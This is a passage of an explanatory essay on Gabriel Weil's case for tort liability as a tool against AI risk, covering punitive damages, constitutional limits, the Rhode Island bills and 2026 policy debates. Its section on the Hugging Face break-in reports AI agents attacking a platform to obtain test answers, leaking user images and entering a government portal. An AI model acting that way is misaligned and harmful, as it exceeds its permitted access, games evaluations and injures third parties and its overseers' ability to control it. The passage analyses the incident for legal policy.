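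Some harms don't give anyone a workable claim. If AI-generated lies swing an election, millions of people may be worse off, but it is hard to see who could prove an injury that a court would compensate. Weil says other policies may be needed here but doesn't propose one. Liability is also hard to establish when a company publishes a model that helps its rivals. Weil imagines Meta releasing a model that brings Chinese developers closer to the lead, which leads OpenAI to hurry, take less care and release something harmful. Meta contributed to the harm, but courts generally hold people responsible only for fairly direct consequences of what they do. Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of its model to build a bioweapon. Weil concludes that some direct regulation of open releases may be warranted. Officials would then have to predict which releases would speed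 up the race between developers, and Weil gives no reason to think they would do this well.

Liability may also push AI development abroad. A foreign developer would still be liable for injuries it caused in the United States, but victims might never collect damages if it kept its assets elsewhere. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments. He concedes that this may not be feasible.

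Foreign governments may also steal a model. Even a company that is liable for the resulting harm may be unable to keep out a state's hackers, so Weil would combine some mandatory security rules with direct government help. Security rules fit his general view more easily than a rule on open releases does, because security experts already know many of the precautions to require.

Finally, lawsuits are a poor way to control governments. The law often shields them from liability, and even where it doesn't, officials care more about political consequences than about damages the treasury will pay. If a government took over the leading AI companies, much of Weil's plan would stop working, though he notes that most ordinary regulation would have the same problem. For government use of AI, he points to "law-following AI", systems designed to obey the law even when their users would prefer otherwise.

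### The argument in September 2026

Weil allows so many exceptions that people who want lawsuits in place of regulation can't easily cite him in support. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticised that position on 17 September 2026, after David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, shared an interview with another investor, Joe Lonsdale. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) agrees with Lonsdale that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but says this is no argument against regulating them. He points out that commercial aviation has, and needs, both liability and regulation.

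Marcus had made the same case to the US Senate in May 2023, when Senator Josh Hawley asked why Congress shouldn't simply let people sue. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing laws left gaps. He writes that by 2026 Hawley supported both liability and regulation.

Weil's claim that liability is superior to both prescriptive and approval regulation could support Lonsdale's position. But in the same article, Weil opposes a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation and suggests that a federal law could coordinate liability with insurance, safety testing and disclosure. He therefore agrees with Marcus that there should be both liability and regulation, but gives liability a much larger role. Ramakrishnan (2026) instead emphasizes ex ante regulation, calling it "urgently required" on the grounds that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse.

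Weil would also dispute Marcus's remark that liability is "pointless" without the right regulation. A clear liability rule could change companies' behaviour years before the first verdict. Weil thinks legislators would probably have to write the rule themselves for that to happen in time.

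## Can courts make these changes, or must legislatures act?

State courts could make most of these changes without legislation, since judges created most of tort law and can revise it. But Weil expects them to make only the smaller ones. The table shows who can make each reform and how likely he thinks it is, based mostly on what he said on AXRP.

| Reform | Who could make it | What Weil expects |
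|---|---|---|
| Treat some AI development as abnormally dangerous | Courts or legislatures | A modest step for courts, though not what they will do by default |
| Read foreseeability broadly | Courts, case by case | Not a large step, but results will vary |
| Award punitive damages without malice or recklessness, for catastrophes that didn't happen | State courts or legislatures, within constitutional limits | Unlikely from courts |
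| Require liability insurance | Legislatures only | Not a large step for a legislature |
| Compensate for the value of a victim's life to the victim | Legislatures, in practice | Not a large step, but it needs a statute |

### What courts could do with existing doctrine

Judges, not juries, decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, so one ruling by a state's highest court would settle the question in that state. Under the test quoted in Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the activity must be uncommon and must "create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks some advanced AI systems meet this test. But judges would first have to accept a view of AI risk, which nobody has yet persuaded them to do, and Weil concedes in his 2024 paper that applying the doctrine to any software project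 would be a substantial innovation.

A court could find reasons not to classify AI development as abnormally dangerous. Whether the activity is "uncommon" depends on whether the judge looks at training the most advanced models, which only a few companies do, or using them, which millions of people do. The doctrine also concerns physical harm, so the classification might not help victims of an AI agent that steals identities, who mainly lose money.

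Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Many states still use an older version of the strict liability test, which tells judges to weigh an activity's value to the community, and AI companies could argue at length that their products are valuable. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that the existing doctrine already fits. Weil falls between the two, and told AXRP he was "mildly optimistic".

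Courts would also have to decide how foreseeable an injury must be. In Weil's example, a driver carelessly cuts you off and delays you by 30 seconds, and two miles later another car hits you at an intersection. You would not have been there at that moment without the delay, but the careless driver is not liable for the crash because nobody could have foreseen it. An AI developer might similarly admit that misaligned systems can hurt people but argue that nobody could have predicted a system that coerced patients into a drug trial.

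An existing rule helps plaintiffs by requiring only that the general type of harm be foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. How much it helps depends on how broadly the judge describes that type. A judge could easily find "harm from a misaligned system" foreseeable, but not "coercion of trial patients by a recruiting agent." There is no single precedent that Weil could ask courts to overturn, so he can only hope that they describe the harm broadly.

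### Punitive damages

The change to punitive damages is much larger. Plaintiffs must currently show malice or recklessness. Weil compares recklessness to very bad negligence, and he expects even ordinary negligence to be hard to prove against an AI developer. Courts would also have to base awards on a disaster that never took place, and he knows of no precedent for this. A state's judges would have to drop the malice requirement for torts in general, not just for AI cases, though Weil thinks this would matter little elsewhere because regulation has already displaced tort claims in many of the other fields with catastrophic risks.

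In 1998 Mitchell Polinsky of Stanford and Steven Shavell of Harvard asked courts for a similar change, arguing that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which a wrongdoer escapes paying. If only one victim in four successfully sues, each award should be four times the harm, so that the wrongdoer pays for all the harm it did. This calculation doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind. Courts have not adopted it. Weil told AXRP that he didn't know why, but guessed that many judges see punitive damages as a way to express society's disapproval, which makes little sense against a company that did nothing malicious.

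Weil thinks his own chances are poor, noting that Polinsky and Shavell are "much more prestigious people than I am". His request also goes further than theirs. They wanted a company to pay for injuries that had happened but had not led to lawsuits, whereas he wants it to pay for injuries that could have happened but did not. He still thinks plaintiffs should make the argument, because winning in even one state would be valuable and losing might bring the issue to legislators' attention.

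### The constitutional limit

A state court that accepted all of this would still be bound by the US Supreme Court's constitutional due process limits on punitive damages. In 2003 the Court struck down an award of $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensatory damages, and said that few awards far above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would survive. In Weil's clinical-trial example, each patient gets $20 million in punitive damages for $100,000 of harm, a ratio of 200 to 1.

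At a ratio of nine to one, each patient could get at most $900,000 in punitive damages, or $90 million for all 100 patients. That is less than a twentieth of the $2 billion due under Weil's calculation. To justify $2 billion at that ratio, the trial would have to cause about $222 million of harm. The limit therefore weakens Weil's plan most when an accident hurts few people but reveals a great danger, which is the kind of case he relies on.

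Klass explains in *Punitive Damages and Valuing Harm* that the 2003 ruling made an exception to the single-digit ratio where compensatory damages are small or the harm is hard to value. She finds that lower courts readily use the exception for small damages but often apply the ratio mechanically when harm is hard to value. Neither part of the exception fits the clinical trial well. A loss of $100,000 per person isn't small, and although the catastrophe is hard to value, the patients didn't suffer it.

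A 2007 Supreme Court ruling may be a bigger obstacle than the ratio. The Court held that a jury may not increase punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, though it may consider their injuries when judging how badly the defendant behaved. Potential harm can count towards the amount, but only potential harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all of Weil's $2 billion is for potential harm to other people. Even if the catastrophe would certainly have killed a particular patient, her 0.2% risk was worth $20,000 at $10 million a life, a thousandth of the punitive damages Weil would give her.

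Weil's formula does avoid the related problem of making a defendant pay several times for the same conduct, because it divides the expected harm among the plaintiffs. Stier writes in *Judicial Review of Individual Punitive Damages Awards* that the Court allows each plaintiff only a personal share of the total punishment to avoid this. But most of the expected harm in Weil's formula is still to people who are not in court.

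Weil thinks a statute could help because part of the Court's concern is fair notice, meaning that a company should be able to know in advance what penalty its conduct might bring. If a legislature had announced that developers would pay for uninsurable risks, and how courts would calculate the amount, no developer could claim surprise. That might persuade the Court to tolerate a higher ratio. A statute would do less to address the 2007 ruling, which rested partly on the unfairness of punishing a defendant for injuries to absent people whose claims it had no chance to contest. A legislature could try to avoid that ruling by making developers pay the government a civil penalty for the risk, but the Constitution also prohibits excessive fines.

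Trout, who defends the nuclear model of capped liability, raises the due process problem in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). He adds that punitive damages would give developers only an indirect and noisy signal about what to fix. If the government could accurately price each developer's risk, he would prefer that it insure the largest losses itself. Government insurance would also require legislation, and accurate pricing would be hard to achieve.

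### Why Weil wants a statute

Weil writes that his case for liability is not "an argument for judge-made law". Companies respond to what they expect to pay, and courts have no credible way to announce a rule in advance, because they decide a case only after somebody gets hurt and sues. If AI advanced very quickly, the first cases might still be on appeal when developers made their most dangerous decisions. A statute could set companies' expectations on the day it passed.

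Two of Weil's reforms need legislation. Courts can't order a whole industry to buy insurance, and legislatures already control what families can recover after a death. Under current statutes, the victim's estate can usually sue for losses before death, such as hospital bills and pain, and relatives can sue for what they lose, such as income and care. In almost every state, nobody can claim for what the victim's life was worth to the victim.

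Taken literally, this has an absurd result for Weil's punitive damages, which are supposed to reflect the compensation that a catastrophe would have required. Instant, painless human extinction would leave no hospital bills and no bereaved relatives, so the compensation would be zero. Weil doubts that a court convinced by the rest of his argument would accept that result. The more practical worry is that awards will undervalue deaths generally, so he proposes that states add the value of the victim's own life to wrongful death claims.

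However, Weil told AXRP that statutes making liability easier "almost never happen", apart from some older ones such as those that let families sue over a death. Tort reform laws nearly always make suing harder, while courts have made it both easier and harder. Many of the state legislators he had talked to about his proposals were afraid to oppose the technology industry.

Weil needs legislators to expand tort liability quickly, though they rarely expand it at all. He replies that the politics of AI liability may differ from those of ordinary tort reform. If a frightening event made legislators consider banning or pausing AI development, a law that merely made companies pay for the harm they cause would look moderate, and he wants a detailed proposal ready when that happens.

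### The Rhode Island bills

In 2025, Rhode Island legislators introduced a bill that Weil helped design, as S 358 in the Senate and H 5224 in the House. It deals with cases where existing law might leave victims with nobody to sue successfully, such as when an AI agent steals identities without its user's knowledge. Weil argues that the developer should pay if everyone between the developer and the victim is innocent.

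The House version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train, as well as heavily fine-tuned versions of them. The developer would be strictly liable to an injured non-user if the model did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human did it. The developer would not be strictly liable if the user, or a company that had modified the model, intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

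Fraud and many other wrongs require a state of mind, such as an intention to deceive, and many people doubt that an AI system has one. Under the bill, if a person who behaved as the system did would have had the relevant intention, the court would presume that the system had it too. The developer could rebut the presumption with evidence in a particular case, but could not argue that AI systems are incapable of having mental states.

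The developer would have two defences. It could show that the system met the standard of care for humans doing the same job, as a self-driving car might by driving as carefully as a good driver. Or it could show a "capabilities failure", meaning that the system performed worse than its user expected but did nothing that would be wrongful in a human. This defence might cover a diagnostic model that missed a tumour if a competent doctor would have missed it too.

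The bill's rule is much narrower than treating AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity like blasting. It resembles the rule for employers, who must pay when a delivery driver carelessly crashes at work, however well they trained the driver. The bill would have helped the victims of identity theft without requiring a judge to classify AI as abnormally dangerous. But it didn't change punitive damages or require insurance, so it left out the parts of Weil's plan that deal with catastrophe.

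TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed the legislation, and Rhode Island did not enact the 2025 version. In February 2026 Representative Carson, one of the sponsors, introduced H 8052, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). The new bill dropped the size threshold, so it would cover even someone fine-tuning a small model, and it would let users sue as well as third parties.

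The new bill also gave developers much more in return. The two defences had applied only to the new strict liability in the 2025 bill, but the 2026 bill made them "absolute", so they would also defeat claims under the common law and existing statutes. A patient who can now sue over a badly designed diagnostic tool might lose that claim if the tool had done no worse than a competent doctor. This comes close to the safe harbors that Weil opposes, although the protection would depend on how the developer's system behaved in the incident, not on whether the developer had followed a checklist. The drafting is also untidy, because the defences refer to "covered models", a term that the 2026 bill no longer defines.

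### Fifty states or one

The Rhode Island proposal became part of a wider argument in 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on many state AI regulations. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, supported the moratorium in an article for *AI Frontiers*. By Weil's account, Frazier feared that companies would have to track dozens of state liability laws, which would be hardest on small developers. He also thought AI norms were too new for courts to apply, and that judges and state governments lacked the expertise to apply them consistently.

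Weil replied to the point about expertise that if governments understand AI poorly, that is a reason to make companies responsible for finding precautions. On the concern about a patchwork of state laws, he said that the basic elements of negligence are much the same in every state, and that strict liability avoids the problem "entirely" because it doesn't tell companies to do anything in particular. Strict liability doesn't prescribe safety tests, so it can't lead one state to require a test that another forbids.

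Weil is right that strict liability laws wouldn't give companies conflicting instructions. But they could differ in whom they cover and what defences they allow, as Rhode Island's did from one year to the next. State insurance requirements could also differ, and companies would have to comply with them. A developer that offers one model nationwide would probably prepare for the strictest state. Weil therefore thinks a single state could achieve a lot, but someone with Frazier's concerns would object to letting that state decide for the other 49.

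Weil grants that there is a case for federal liability rules, since AI companies operate nationally. He objected to removing state law with nothing to replace it, and he had little confidence that Congress would act. The Senate took the moratorium out of the bill in July 2025.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

The kind of event Weil had been describing took place in July 2026. About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint California later filed. Hugging Face said the agents seemed to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and that five customer datasets were accessed. OpenAI has since admitted that its agents also leaked images from 53 ChatGPT users and broke into a nonpublic Australian Medicare portal, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*.

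This looks much like a near miss, yet under current law Hugging Face could probably recover little beyond its own costs unless it proved OpenAI was reckless. The 2025 Rhode Island bill might not have helped. OpenAI was running the agents itself, and the bill's strict liability rule would not have applied if OpenAI could reasonably have anticipated the attack. Hugging Face would then have had to prove negligence, though evidence that OpenAI should have anticipated the attack would make that easier.

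On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance, an interference with rights that the community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. The state is asking the court to stop the alleged practices, order the surrender of any profits from them, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of two OpenAI entities.

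The suit will test the view of Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer who has brought several cases against AI companies and told Axios that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much of what is needed. Even a complete victory would differ from what Weil proposes, because the penalties would depend on the number of violations and not on how close any of them came to disaster. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, though the count could be far higher. The court orders might matter more to OpenAI, but to write them a judge may have to decide which safeguards are good enough, and Weil doubts that even regulators know that.

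OpenAI's response shows why Weil wants strict liability. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports that the company objected to being singled out for a problem that it said every major AI lab had identified. This could be a useful defence in a negligence case, because a plaintiff would struggle to point to a careful company that had solved the problem, but it would be irrelevant under strict liability.

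The incident gave liability unusual political support in Washington. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, that the White House wanted lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, but experts warned that existing law might not cover rogue agents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

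Not every liability bill would do what Weil wants. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, published a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm their systems cause. The bill would not cover the near misses that Weil's plan depends on unless its threshold for a catastrophe were fairly low.

Weil responded to the year's events in *Just Security* on 30 October, arguing that current law falls short. Weil's three proposed changes are meant to make AI companies liable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. In December 2026, the news site Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would partly achieve Weil's first aim. The draft also includes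 ex ante regulation, including government evaluators inside AI companies and a power to block dangerous models. It would leave stronger state laws in place, so a state could still adopt the rest of Weil's plan.
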